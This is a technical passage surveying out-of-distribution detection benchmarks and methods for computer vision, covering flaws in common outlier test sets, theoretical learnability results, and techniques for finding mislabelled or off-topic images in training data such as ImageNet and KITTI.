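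SegmentMeIfYouCan (2021) returned to real photographs and has two tasks. In the first, the detector must find unknown objects anywhere in the scene, such as an animal beside the road. In the second, it must find any obstacle on the road ahead, whether or not the obstacle's class is known. The benchmark scores whole objects as well as pixels, so detecting one large obstacle cannot make up for missing several small ones. The more recent nu-OWODB benchmark tests object detection in driving scenes, where the system must draw a box around each object instead of labelling every pixel.

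### Unknown objects in object detectors

An object detector finds the regions that contain objects and assigns each object a known class. An object from an unknown class, such as a horse, can cause an error at either step. If the horse looks enough like an object of interest, the detector draws a box around it and has to assign it a known class, such as "pedestrian". Otherwise, the detector treats the horse as background and draws no box. Training makes such misses more likely because unlabeled objects in the training images count as background.

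Adding an outlier score to each box can correct only the first error, since an object without a box has nothing to score. Despite its name, Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring does not solve this problem. The boxes in this method, which Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) tested on image classification, are ranges of feature values:

1. Divide the training images of each class into groups with similar patterns of activity in the network.
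2. Record the lowest and highest value of each monitored feature in each group.
3. For a new image, count how many features fall outside a group's ranges. Use the lowest count among the groups of the predicted class as the outlier score.

If a group's ranges are 0 to 1 and 2 to 5, an image with the values 1.4 and 3 gets a count of 1. The method needs far less storage than nearest neighbours. Its features include each channel's highest and lowest response anywhere in the image, which averaging would hide. Its accuracy on individual objects within a scene is unknown.

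Tests of unknown-object detection have sometimes counted correct detections as errors. The usual procedure runs a detector on images that supposedly contain no known classes and counts an error for every box that the outlier filter accepts. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025) found known objects in 104 of the 1,852 images in a widely used test set. If a detector correctly boxed a car in one of these images and the filter accepted the box, the test counted an error. These objects made up about 13% of all detections and raised FPR95 by 5.6 to 9.9 percentage points, depending on the training set.

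Conversely, Wu and colleagues estimate that an unlabelled unknown object appears in 17% of the normal test images from BDD-100K, a driving data set, and 9% of those from PASCAL-VOC, a set of everyday photographs. A threshold set to accept 95% of the boxes in these images is therefore too lenient, because some of those boxes contain outliers.

To replace the faulty test set, they built one set of 1,000 images with near-OOD objects and another with far-OOD objects or no recognisable object. An automatic detector removed images that contained known classes. They also asked a language model for categories that resemble the known classes, collected about 2,000 pictures of them, and trained each object detector to treat everything in those pictures as background. The table shows how many false boxes three detectors trained on BDD-100K produced on the two new test sets combined.

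| Detector | Original | With a nearest-neighbour filter | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | 1,367 | 734 | 218 | 127 |
| Faster R-CNN | 4,210 | 2,115 | 636 | 374 |
| RT-DETR | 4,365 | 2,660 | 1,393 | 765 |

Fine-tuning alone removed 84% of YOLOv10's false boxes, and adding the filter brought the reduction to 91%. The 91% figure depends on a threshold set after removing unusual-looking normal objects. With those objects included, Wu and colleagues' reported error rates imply that about 150 false boxes would remain, a reduction of 89%. Fine-tuning lowered YOLOv10's mean average precision, the standard measure of accuracy on known objects, by about one percentage point.

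A developer can also use the method to correct a specific mistake after deployment. In one test, the detector marked pedestrians more than 1,000 times in pictures of horses. Fine-tuning on 100 other horse pictures reduced the number of these errors to about 300.

However, the count of false boxes does not include objects the detector misses. A detector that drew no boxes would get a perfect score of zero. Fine-tuning also trains the detector to ignore unfamiliar objects rather than report them, which suits a system that counts pedestrians. Ignoring a horse is riskier in a car, where mistaking it for a pedestrian might at least trigger the brakes, so a car that uses this detector still needs a separate way to detect obstacles, such as pixel-level scoring or a distance sensor.

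## How accurate detectors are and what limits them

For years, accuracy figures for whole-image detectors were hard to compare because research groups chose different outlier sets and some tuned their methods on the test images. Zhang and colleagues ran nearly 40 methods through the same tests in their OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark. Researchers have found faults in several common outlier sets, and some doubt that image classifiers are suited to detecting outliers.

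### Results on a common benchmark

OpenOOD v1.5 supplies separate outliers for tuning, and their classes do not appear among the test outliers. For ImageNet, though, the tuning images come from the same collection as one of the test sets. The table gives AUROCs for seven post-hoc detectors, using a ResNet-18 classifier for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
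|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| ViM | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| ReAct | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| ASH | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

Of the seven detectors, ASH has the highest AUROCs on ImageNet and the lowest on CIFAR-10. The nearest-neighbour detector ranks first on near-OOD images with CIFAR-10 and last with ImageNet. On ImageNet, ASH improves on the 2016 baseline, maximum softmax probability, by about 0.11 in AUROC for far-OOD images but only 0.02 for near-OOD ones.

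Outlier exposure, which trains on example outliers, helped mainly when the test outliers resembled those examples. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, it had an AUROC of 0.88 on near-OOD images, compared with 0.81 for the best post-hoc detector. On far-OOD images, its AUROC was 0.81, slightly below the 0.83 for relative Mahalanobis.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a harder version of the ImageNet test, in which the normal images include corrupted, redrawn and newly collected pictures of the trained classes. Near-OOD AUROC fell by more than 0.10 for most detectors, and from 0.76 to 0.61 for the maximum softmax probability. Researchers who want a camera-trap classifier to keep working in fog should therefore expect many more false alarms than the standard results suggest.

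### Trained classes among the outliers

An outlier set for ImageNet should contain none of ImageNet's thousand classes, not even in the background. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked 400 random images from each of the common outlier sets for these classes. They found them in 59.5% of the images from Places, a set of scenes, and in 57.0% of those from Species, a set of plants, animals and fungi. The share was 25.6% for Textures, 4.9% for OpenImage-O and 2.5% for a set of plants from iNaturalist.

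Some of these images come from classes that overlap with ImageNet's by definition. Places has a class "hayfield", for example, and ImageNet has "hay". Others happen to show an ImageNet class, such as a picture filed under "striped" in Textures that shows a zebra.

Outlier test images that also contain an object from a training class can make a better detector look worse. One shows a flying fox in front of some oranges, and "orange" is an ImageNet class. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with high confidence and accepted the image, which counted as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and rejected the image, which counted as a success. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed such images from Species, FPR95 improved by 33% for Mahalanobis and 26% for the maximum softmax probability, so the faulty images had also made the difference between the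 two methods look smaller.

The problem also affects OpenOOD v1.5. In SSB-hard, one of its two near-OOD sets for ImageNet, 41.6% of the sampled images showed trained classes. A perfect detector that scored every true outlier above every normal image, and treated the other 41.6% as ordinary ImageNet pictures, would have an AUROC of 0.584 + 0.416 × 0.5, or about 0.79. In tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues, the classifier EVA02-L reached 0.93, which it could only do by giving high outlier scores to many pictures of trained classes. A higher AUROC on this set therefore does not always mean a better detector.

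Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement called NINCO ("no ImageNet class objects"), which has 5,879 images in 64 classes. They inspected every image themselves, with a network's five best guesses shown beside it as a reminder of which of the thousand ImageNet classes to look for, and dropped any image they were unsure about. They also interpreted the class names broadly. One keyword for ImageNet's "orangutan" class refers to the Bornean species, but they left out Sumatran orangutans too, because a detector could reasonably accept them.

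### New objects or new conditions

A clean outlier set can still differ from ImageNet in how its creators collected the pictures, and a detector might respond to that difference instead of the unfamiliar objects. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to remove it in *ImageNet-OOD* by taking 31,807 images in 637 classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet's thousand classes. They excluded broader and narrower versions of the trained classes. They also excluded all living things, because the category tree treats them inconsistently. For example, "herbivore" contains pictures of cattle but has no recorded link to the trained class "cattle". They then spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart from the trained ones by eye, and six more hours removing mislabelled images.

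One study compared the two kinds of shift using ImageNet-R, which shows trained classes in other artistic styles, and ImageNet-OOD, which shows new classes in a familiar style. It grouped images from both sets by their distance from the nearest ImageNet image, measured with features from a separate network. At similar distances, recent detectors such as energy, ViM and ReAct were better at flagging familiar objects in a new style than new objects in a familiar style. Zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich left the classifier's answer unchanged but moved the picture's ViM and ReAct scores by nearly 40% in a ranking against ImageNet-OOD images.

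Across nine detectors and 13 network designs, the newer methods had very little advantage over the maximum softmax probability on ImageNet-OOD. Yang and colleagues traced the newer methods' gains on earlier benchmarks mainly to normal images that the classifier had mislabelled. The newer methods flag fewer of these images, which raises AUROC without catching more outliers. This change is worse for a developer who wants an alarm when the classifier makes a mistake.

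### Outliers from inside ImageNet

The hardest current test for ImageNet detectors comes from ImageNet's own validation set. The ReImageNet project checked the labels of all 50,000 images and left 2,597 without a class. Rozumnyi and colleagues asked two annotators to examine each of these independently. The annotators had a language model's description, the original label, reverse image search results and two lists of ImageNet classes to rule out. One list gave the classes that a vision-language model ranked closest to the image, and the other gave classes people often confuse with the original label. If the two annotators disagreed, a third joined them, and the image received a verdict only if all three agreed.

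They found a trained class in 962 of the images and could not decide on another 980. The remaining 655, which make up Fi-ImageNet-1k, show identifiable things from 522 classes outside ImageNet's thousand. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, originally labeled "electric ray". In 358 of the images, the object is a close relative of the class on the label, such as another breed of the same animal.

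Rozumnyi and colleagues combined eight classifiers with 21 post-hoc detectors. For each outlier set, the table gives the FPR95 of three of the classifiers, each with whichever detector did best on that set.

| Outlier set | ResNet-50 | DINOv3 | EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 31.4% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 44.9% | 8.6% | 5.8% |
| NINCO | 59.4% | 18.1% | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 64.1% | 38.4% | 18.8% |
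| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 80.2% | 64.4% | 65.0% |

DINOv3's FPR95 of 64.4% was the best result of any classifier on Fi-ImageNet-1k. With 655 images, the margin of error is under four percentage points, so chance cannot explain the gap to NINCO. Even the hardest older set had a lower FPR95, 48.2% with EVA02-L, and about a third of its images show trained classes.

Fi-ImageNet-1k tests detectors on look-alikes, so its error rates do not apply to outliers in general. The people who built ImageNet had already accepted these images as examples of trained classes, and the 655 images are only 1.3% of the validation set. The error rates may also be high because ImageNet's training images were collected in a similar way and presumably include similar mistakes. A classifier trained on barbs labeled "electric ray" would be unlikely to flag another barb as unusual.

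Detectors that compare images with class names did better on these look-alikes, but only with suitable negative names. The next table gives FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k for different lists of names, both as an average over eight vision-language models and for SigLIP 2, the best of them.

| Negative names | Average of eight models | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 71.8% |
| WordNet words far from the trained classes | 74.6% | 68.9% |
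| Likely outliers from a language model (EOE) | 70.2% | 64.6% |
| Twenty look-alikes of each trained class, from GPT-5.4 | 58.6% | 51.3% |
| WordNet words and look-alikes together | 58.8% | 51.2% |
| The true names of the outliers | 13.8% | 6.0% |

No combination that a user could deploy had an FPR95 below 51%. The last row uses the correct names, so it only measures how well the models could separate the images if someone supplied them. Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that the models' features are good enough and that the main obstacle is not having those names.

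Look-alike names alone work poorly for other outliers. On the iNaturalist plants, replacing WordNet words with look-alike names raised average FPR95 from 1.2% to 40.4%. Over 13 older sets, FPR95 averaged 46.8% with the combined list, 47.2% with WordNet words and 58.3% with look-alike names, so the combined list is the safest default. Ordinary classifiers also remain strong on less deceptive images. On NINCO, EVA02-L averaged 16.9% without any names, compared with 40.7% for the combined list.

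### How training changes the results

Krumpl and colleagues found that outlier detection improved with classifier accuracy only up to a point, although researchers have often assumed that a more accurate classifier makes a better outlier detector. They ran 21 detectors on eight outlier sets, using 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with different training recipes. Average AUROC rose with classification accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, and then declined slightly. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 below that level and −0.08 above it.

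Most of the models in the lower range had undergone adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the model and tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary images. The rise may therefore be due more to that technique than to accuracy in general. In the upper range, the training recipes include MixUp, which blends two training images, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. These techniques bring the features closer together and narrow the range of the top logits, so normal images and outliers overlap more.

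The decline was steep for SCALE and ReAct but negligible for GEN and GRAM. GRAM records how strongly features vary together in many layers of the network and checks whether a new image fits the usual pattern. SCALE still had the best average rank, 5.2 out of 21, but GRAM came second with 6.5 and was more consistent.

GRAM was one of the weaker methods in OpenOOD v1.5, with a near-OOD AUROC of 0.62 on ImageNet. Krumpl and colleagues got better results with code that follows the original method more closely. The change of code probably accounts for part of the improvement, so a low leaderboard position can reflect a poor implementation.

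The type of outlier explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The match between model and detector explained another 21%, far more than the choice of model or detector alone. Modern training recipes do not always make detection worse. When Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with AugMix, which mixes several altered copies of the same picture, the ASH detector's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet rose from 0.78 to 0.82.

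Krumpl and colleagues consider the top methods on established benchmarks a reasonable choice for a classifier trained with a standard recipe. If the classifier was trained with heavy regularisation or a newer recipe, they recommend using nearest neighbours, GRAM or relative Mahalanobis, or testing detectors on the developer's own model. Their main study covers only one network design, although a smaller check on vision transformers gave consistent results.

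They also measured AUROC separately for normal images that the classifier had labelled correctly and for those it had labelled wrongly. The maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.91 with the correctly labelled images but only 0.68 with the wrongly labelled ones, while GRAM had 0.90 with both. A low maximum softmax probability can therefore mean that an image is hard to classify rather than that it is an outlier.

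### The case that classifiers answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues see this confusion as a basic flaw in the approach. A distance score measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images, and an uncertainty score measures how uncertain the classifier is about which of its classes the image belongs to. Neither measures whether the image comes from a different source, and Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment to the scores can change that.

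Their case against distance scores starts from the network described earlier that never learned to tell dogs from cats, so that its Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of just 0.537 on dogs. To see how much information was missing in larger networks, they ran what they call an oracle test:

1. Take a finished ImageNet classifier and compute its features for normal images and for outliers.
2. Train a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart, using their true identities.
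3. Measure its AUROC on normal images and outliers held out from step 2.

Unlike a real detector, the oracle sees the outliers in advance, so its result is an estimate of the best that any detector could do with those features. On ImageNet-OOD, the oracle's AUROC was more than 0.05 below a perfect score even with the largest DINOv2 model.

Real detectors did worse than the oracle, largely because most features are irrelevant to detecting any given kind of outlier. When Li and colleagues used the outliers to pick the 32 to 256 directions in feature space that worked best, the Mahalanobis detector improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse for textures and plants, so a developer who does not know which outliers to expect cannot choose the right directions.

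Uncertainty scores can fail because a model may be uncertain about normal images or confident about outliers. An ImageNet photograph that shows objects from several trained classes can make a model uncertain, and the AUROC for separating such photographs from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6. A small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

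More elaborate measures of uncertainty have the same problem. Ensembles and Bayesian methods estimate uncertainty from how much the predictions of several plausible models differ for an image. As the training set grows, the data rule out more of these models and the predictions differ less, even though outliers still exist. In an experiment with images of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, adding normal training images made a Bayesian detector worse.

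Li and colleagues also found limits to other remedies. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with an extra "other" class of cups and skyscrapers. The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but often failed to reject hamsters and mice. Outlier exposure improved a CIFAR-10 classifier's detection of most new classes, but reduced its accuracy by over 10% on familiar objects under changed conditions.

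Density models measure something closer to the right quantity, but they leave out half of it. If a share π of incoming images are outliers, the probability that image x is one of them is

P(outlier | x) = π p_out(x) / [π p_out(x) + (1 − π) p_in(x)]

where p_in and p_out are the densities of normal images and outliers. A density model estimates only p_in. Suppose normal data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and outliers follow one with mean 2 and the same variance. The values −2 and 2 are equally rare among normal data, so a perfect model of p_in gives them the same outlier score. Yet 2 is about seven times as likely under the outlier distribution as under the normal one, while −2 is about 400 times as likely under the normal distribution.

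### How far the objections go

These scores come with no guarantee, but they can still be useful when unfamiliar images happen to produce unusual features or weak logits. This happens often with far-OOD images, as ASH's AUROC of 0.96 on ImageNet indicates. Li and colleagues acknowledge that detectors sometimes perform reasonably well on benchmarks.

The oracle test also doesn't prove that the oracle's remaining mistakes, which the paper calls "irreducible error", are unavoidable. The oracle is a linear classifier, so it can only draw a flat boundary, and a nearest-neighbour detector might separate groups that it cannot. The test covers only the final features, whereas GRAM uses earlier layers, which may hold details that the last layer has lost.

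The strongest counterargument is that broad pretraining gives a model more varied features. In the tables by Li and colleagues, the maximum logit's FPR95 on ImageNet-OOD falls from 80% with a ResNet-50 to 45% with the largest DINOv2. Zhang and colleagues compared two networks of the same design and size, and the one with DINOv2's pretraining beat the ordinary ImageNet classifier in every detection test. Li and colleagues agree that extensive pretraining is useful but maintain that it does not fix the mismatch.

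Some of the gain, however, comes from models that have already seen the supposed outliers. EVA02-L and DINOv3 have nearly the same FPR95 on NINCO, but EVA02-L scores 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD and DINOv3 scores 38.4%. EVA02-L's training included ImageNet-21K, the source of the ImageNet-OOD pictures. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in other models, whose AUROC rose sharply after training on ImageNet-21K while their accuracy barely changed. This prior exposure helps if a system will mostly encounter everyday objects that large collections cover, but the resulting scores are weaker evidence that it will detect a newly described species or a new kind of factory defect.

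The results with true names on Fi-ImageNet-1k support both sides. SigLIP 2 accepted only 6% of the outliers when it had their names, so its features contain the information needed to detect them. But Li and colleagues argue that a deployed system usually lacks such advance information about which outliers to look for.

### What theory allows

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) continue theoretical work that Fang and others began in 2022 on whether any method could solve the problem with enough normal training data. Under the standard definition they use, a problem is learnable if some algorithm's error approaches the best achievable as its training set grows. The algorithm trains only on normal data and must succeed whichever of the permitted outliers appear later. Fang and colleagues found a condition that every learnable case must meet, and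 used it to prove that detection is impossible to learn in several settings.

When outliers overlap with normal data, a detector trained only on normal data may be unable to reach the best possible accuracy. Suppose each image is a single number, normal images are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and half of all test images are outliers. If the outliers are spread evenly from 8 to 12, the best detector flags everything above 8. If they are spread evenly from −2 to 2, the best detector flags everything below 2. Each is wrong 10% of the time, but the training data are identical in both cases, so no algorithm can determine from them which rule to use. A detector that flags only numbers outside the normal range misses half the outliers in either case and is wrong 25% of the time, however much normal data it has.

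The theorems do not rule out detection in every case. Fang and colleagues point out that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice, and they offer theoretical support for several existing methods. For instance, one rule can work for many kinds of outliers if the outliers never overlap with the normal data.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, describe the earlier theory as highly pessimistic and relax one of its requirements, uniform learnability, which means that a single number of training images is enough in every case. Non-uniform learnability lets the number depend on the case. For example, a nearest-neighbour detector needs more training images to separate outliers from normal images when the gap between them can be smaller. No fixed number is enough for every possible gap, although some number may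 be enough for each one.

With this change, Garov and Chaudhuri turn several negative results into positive ones and give an algorithm for each learnable case. More data would still not help in the example with overlapping numbers, where the developer needs some information about the outliers.

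## Finding mislabelled and off-topic images in training sets

An ordinary photograph of a dog can be an outlier in a training set if its label is "cat". Most of the methods below therefore compare each image with its label, and one also searches for images that fit none of the classes.

### How many labels are wrong

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes the ReImageNet project and reports that about 12% of ImageNet's original validation labels are wrong. It also reports that 33.3% of the images show objects from several ImageNet classes and that 3.8% (1,886 images) show none. The 12% appears to include these 1,886 images. Rozumnyi and colleagues started from a different count, 2,597, presumably because the team was still revising its labels.

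The researchers trained seven annotators and organised the work in four stages:

1. The researchers divided the thousand classes into 97 groups of related ones and assigned these to the annotators, so that nobody had to keep all the classes in mind.
2. For each class, an annotator looked through the images and wrote a definition based on what they show. The class "tiger cat", for example, contains striped tabbies, oncillas and tigers.
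3. For each image, an annotator drew boxes around the objects that stand out at first sight and named them. The software suggested boxes and showed the 20 classes that a CLIP model ranked highest, with example pictures.
4. The annotators then began a second pass with the final definitions and with suggestions from multimodal language models.

The team first tried to label every visible object, but the result depended on how hard each person looked. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* describes the trial that led to the second pass. Annotators reviewed images on which GPT-4o disagreed with their labels, without knowing which suggestion came from which source. In about half of the cases, they adopted the model's answer or added it to theirs.

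Some errors are obvious, such as a suspension bridge labelled "pier", but others need research. One snake labelled "Saharan horned viper" is a sidewinder, a nearly identical species, which the team confirmed by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The new labels will contain mistakes too, because the annotators are not experts on such species and the models' suggestions may have influenced them.

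An earlier estimate, from Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller in 2021, was about 6%, based on a recheck of only 5,440 images. Volkov and colleagues report that 1,398 of these showed a different class from the recorded one, 891 showed no listed class, and 597 showed several classes, including the recorded one. The three groups make up 5.8% of the validation set, or 4.6% without the last group. ReImageNet's figure is much higher at least partly because its annotators examined every image.

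Neither figure covers ImageNet's training set, and the 12% may not apply there because the training set differs from the validation set. Some training sets are clearly worse. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) gives error rates of 19% for Food-101N, a set of food photographs, and 38% for the part of Clothing1M that has verified labels.

### Confident learning

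Confident learning estimates how often annotators confused each class with each other class, then flags that many images. It works in five steps:

1. Split the data set into several parts. For each part, train a classifier on all the others and use it to compute class probabilities for the images left out. No image then helps to train the model that judges it.
2. For each class, average the probability of that class over all the images that carry its label. This average is the threshold for the class.
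3. For each image, find the classes whose probability exceeds their threshold. If there are several, take the most probable one. Call this the image's confident class.
4. Count the images with each combination of recorded label and confident class. Scale the counts up to allow for images that exceeded no threshold.
5. For each pair of different classes, flag the estimated number of images, starting with those where the other class's probability exceeds the recorded label's by the widest margin.

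Suppose the threshold for each class is the average probability the classifier gives that class on images with that label, which is 0.6 for dog and 0.65 for cat. An image labelled cat has probabilities of 0.2 for cat, 0.7 for dog and 0.1 for fox. Its dog probability is above the dog threshold, so it counts as a probable dog with the wrong label. If the probabilities were 0.35 for cat and 0.55 for dog, the image would not count, even though dog would still be the most probable class. Separate thresholds are useful because a classifier may predict some classes with consistently lower probability than others.

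Suppose 1,000 images are labelled cat. Of these, 800 have a confident class, which is cat for 760 and dog for 40. The method estimates that 40/800 × 1,000 = 50 of the images labelled cat show dogs. It then flags the 50 images labelled cat whose dog probability exceeds their cat probability by the most.

### Watching a network learn

Confident learning needs several training runs, but a developer can look for mislabelled images with only one by recording the network's predictions as it trains. Although the network also trains on the wrong labels, it tends to learn the patterns that most labels follow before it memorises the exceptions, so for a while it will classify a mislabelled image of a dog as a dog.

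The table shows invented probabilities for such an image over three epochs (passes through the training set). The margin is the logarithm of the highest probability among the other classes minus the logarithm of the recorded label's probability.

| Epoch | Cat (recorded label) | Dog | Fox | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 3.11 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 2.59 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.22 |
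| Average probabilities | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.25 |

By the third epoch the network has begun to memorise the label, and the negative margin makes the image look correctly labelled. Averaging the probabilities over all the epochs preserves the early evidence. If p̄ₖ is the average probability of class k and y is the recorded label, the outlier score is

S = max_{k≠y} log p̄ₖ − log p̄_y

For this image, S = log 0.7 − log 0.2 = 1.25. A positive score means another class had a higher average probability than the recorded class. The "logit margin" uses the logarithms of the averaged probabilities in place of logits.

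Other methods use the same training record differently. Co-teaching uses the current loss on the recorded label, which is high when the network gives that label a low probability. Dataset Cartography averages the label's probability over the epochs. Area under the margin (AUM) averages a margin computed from the logits at each epoch.

### Which method finds the most wrong labels

Pickler and colleagues described each method by three choices: whether the predictions come from a model that trained on the image, how to measure disagreement between a prediction and a label, and how to combine measurements from different epochs. They used this scheme to find combinations that they believe nobody had tried, and tested eight of them, including the logit margin on averaged probabilities.

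In one test, each method flags as many images as there are wrong labels and is scored by the share of wrong labels it misses. In a set of 50,000 images with 10,000 wrong labels, each method flags 10,000 images, and random guessing would miss 80% of the wrong labels. A method that misses 7% leaves 700 wrong labels in place and flags 700 correct ones, because each wrong label it misses means it has flagged a correct one instead.

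The next table gives the share of wrong labels that four methods missed. The column for confident learning refers to the version described above.

| Data set | Wrong labels | Loss at last epoch | Confident learning | AUM | Margin on averaged probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, labels changed at random | 20% | 9.0% | 15.0% | 7.1% | 7.2% |
| CIFAR-100, labels changed within fixed pairs of classes | 20% | 49.3% | 37.7% | 22.2% | 17.7% |
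| CIFAR-10N, real human errors | 9% | 33.9% | 41.6% | 23.9% | 23.4% |
| Clothing1M, real errors | 38% | 32.3% | 38.3% | 29.1% | 28.4% |
| Food-101N, real errors | 19% | 43.8% | 60.1% | 37.7% | 35.1% |

The margin on averaged probabilities was the most reliable measure across 17 tests, ten on images and seven on tabular data, but it was not always the best. On Food-101N, Dataset Cartography's measure missed 33.1%, two percentage points fewer than the margin. The margin helped most when annotators had confused particular pairs of classes, and the results on CIFAR-10N and Clothing1M suggest that many real errors are of this kind.

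Because a fixed budget might disadvantage confident learning, which sets its own number of images to flag, Pickler and colleagues repeated the comparison using that number. On Food-101N, confident learning missed 52.3% of the wrong labels, while the averaged margin missed 27.3%. The researchers also found no consistent benefit in judging images with models that had not been trained on them. This may be because each of those models has less training data, or because probabilities from different models are not comparable.

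The test is easier than real cleaning in some ways. It assumes that developers know the share of wrong labels in advance, which they rarely do, and that reviewers correct every flagged label perfectly, which they do not. Pickler and colleagues used only convolutional networks for the images and left out methods that rely on foundation models. The wrong labels were random changes or honest mistakes, so the test does not cover samples planted by someone trying to avoid detection.

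Methods for finding mislabelled images can fail when most of the labels in a class are wrong. In one Clothing1M class, 1,185 of 1,334 labels were wrong, and most methods did no better than chance. A network learns the majority pattern first, and in this class that pattern was the labelling error. Correctly labelled images that are hard to recognise can also be flagged, so someone has to check the flagged images before changing anything.

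### Off-topic images and near duplicates

A classifier's probabilities cover only the listed classes, so they are a poor guide to images that belong to none of them. SelfClean, from Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits*, works with distances between features instead. It first trains a network on the data set itself without using the labels. The preferred training method, DINO, teaches the network to produce matching outputs for different views of the same picture. SelfClean then runs three searches:

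- For off-topic images, it starts with every image in a group of its own and repeatedly merges the two groups whose closest members are nearest to each other. An image that joins a large group only near the end is suspicious.
- For near duplicates, it ranks all pairs of images by distance, closest first.
- For label errors, it compares an image's distance a to the nearest image with the same label with its distance b to the nearest image with a different label.

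With higher values for more suspicious images, the label score is

S(x) = a² / (a² + b²)

Suppose an image labelled "cat" lies 0.4 from the nearest other "cat" and 0.1 from the nearest "dog". Its score is 0.4²/(0.4² + 0.1²), or 0.94. If the distances were swapped, the score would be 0.06. The score uses only the nearest image with the same label and the nearest with a different label, so two copies of a dog image that are both labelled "cat" would both get low scores, and the error would be missed. It therefore makes sense to deal with near duplicates before looking for label errors.

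Near duplicates are not outliers, but they distort test results when one copy is in the training set and the other in the test set. The automatic version of SelfClean estimated that near duplicates made up 14.8% of Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of skin photographs.

The best features depend on what the developer is looking for. Gröger and colleagues added X-rays, altered copies and wrong labels to STL-10, a small set of everyday photographs, and measured the average precision of SelfClean's rankings.

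| Features | Off-topic images | Near duplicates | Label errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet classifier | 1.6% | 24.6% | 63.0% |
| DINO trained on ImageNet | 13.7% | 6.1% | 69.5% |
| DINO trained on the data set itself | 27.4% | 47.1% | 24.8% |

Learning features from the data set itself, as SelfClean normally does, worked best for finding off-topic images and duplicates. ImageNet features were much better for finding label errors, probably because STL-10's classes resemble ImageNet's. A developer with everyday photographs could use both kinds of features, but the ImageNet features' advantage for label errors may not carry over to specialised images. On skin photographs with 5% of the labels changed, DINO features learned from the data set itself had an average precision of 13.5%, compared with 11.6% for the ImageNet classifier and 11.0% for confident learning.

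Real errors were harder to find than these figures suggest. SelfClean's average precision on label errors verified in earlier work was 47.8% for Food-101N, compared with 30.7% for other approaches, and 8.4% for ImageNet, compared with 4.3%. On ImageNet, a reviewer would therefore still have to look through many correctly labelled images to find most of the known errors.

People also checked the 50 highest-ranked images or pairs for each kind of problem in four data sets. In nine of the 12 comparisons, they confirmed significantly more problems among these than among 50 chosen at random.

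SelfClean can set its own cut-off from the distribution of scores, but this automatic mode flags images conservatively. It estimated that each kind of problem affected less than 1% of ImageNet, whereas ReImageNet's annotators found that about 12% of the validation labels were wrong. A low automatic count is therefore weak evidence that a data set is clean. Gröger and colleagues also warn that the ranking may flag valid images, such as pictures of rare diseases, so they advise against deleting everything it flags.

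### Errors in boxes and masks

Labels for object detection can be wrong in more ways than labels that only name a class. An annotator may choose the wrong class, misplace a box, draw one around nothing or overlook an object. Overlooked objects are the hardest to find because there is no label to check, so someone has to search the whole image.

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, estimated how likely each box drawn around a person was to contain a pedestrian, using 1,497 images from KITTI, a driving data set. Annotators drew boxes around every person they could find. For each box, at least 11 people then answered whether it contained a real human, and at least 11 answered what that person was doing. Multiplying the share who saw a real human by the share who saw someone standing or walking gives a probability that the box contains a pedestrian.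 If the shares are 90% and 80%, the probability is 0.72.

The original labels included 896 pedestrians. The researchers counted only clear cases of reasonable size and ignored regions that KITTI marks as unlabelled, but still found 97 more pedestrians and 109 badly placed boxes. They conclude that at least 18% of the pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate.

Automatic methods usually look for such errors by running an object detector and checking the boxes that match no recorded label. Of the 330 errors, counting the marked regions, the detector YOLOX covered 186 with its boxes and Cascade R-CNN covered 260. YOLOX therefore missed 44%, and under looser rules that included very small pedestrians, up to 66% of the errors went unnoticed. A better score cannot recover these errors, because it only ranks the boxes that the detector proposes.

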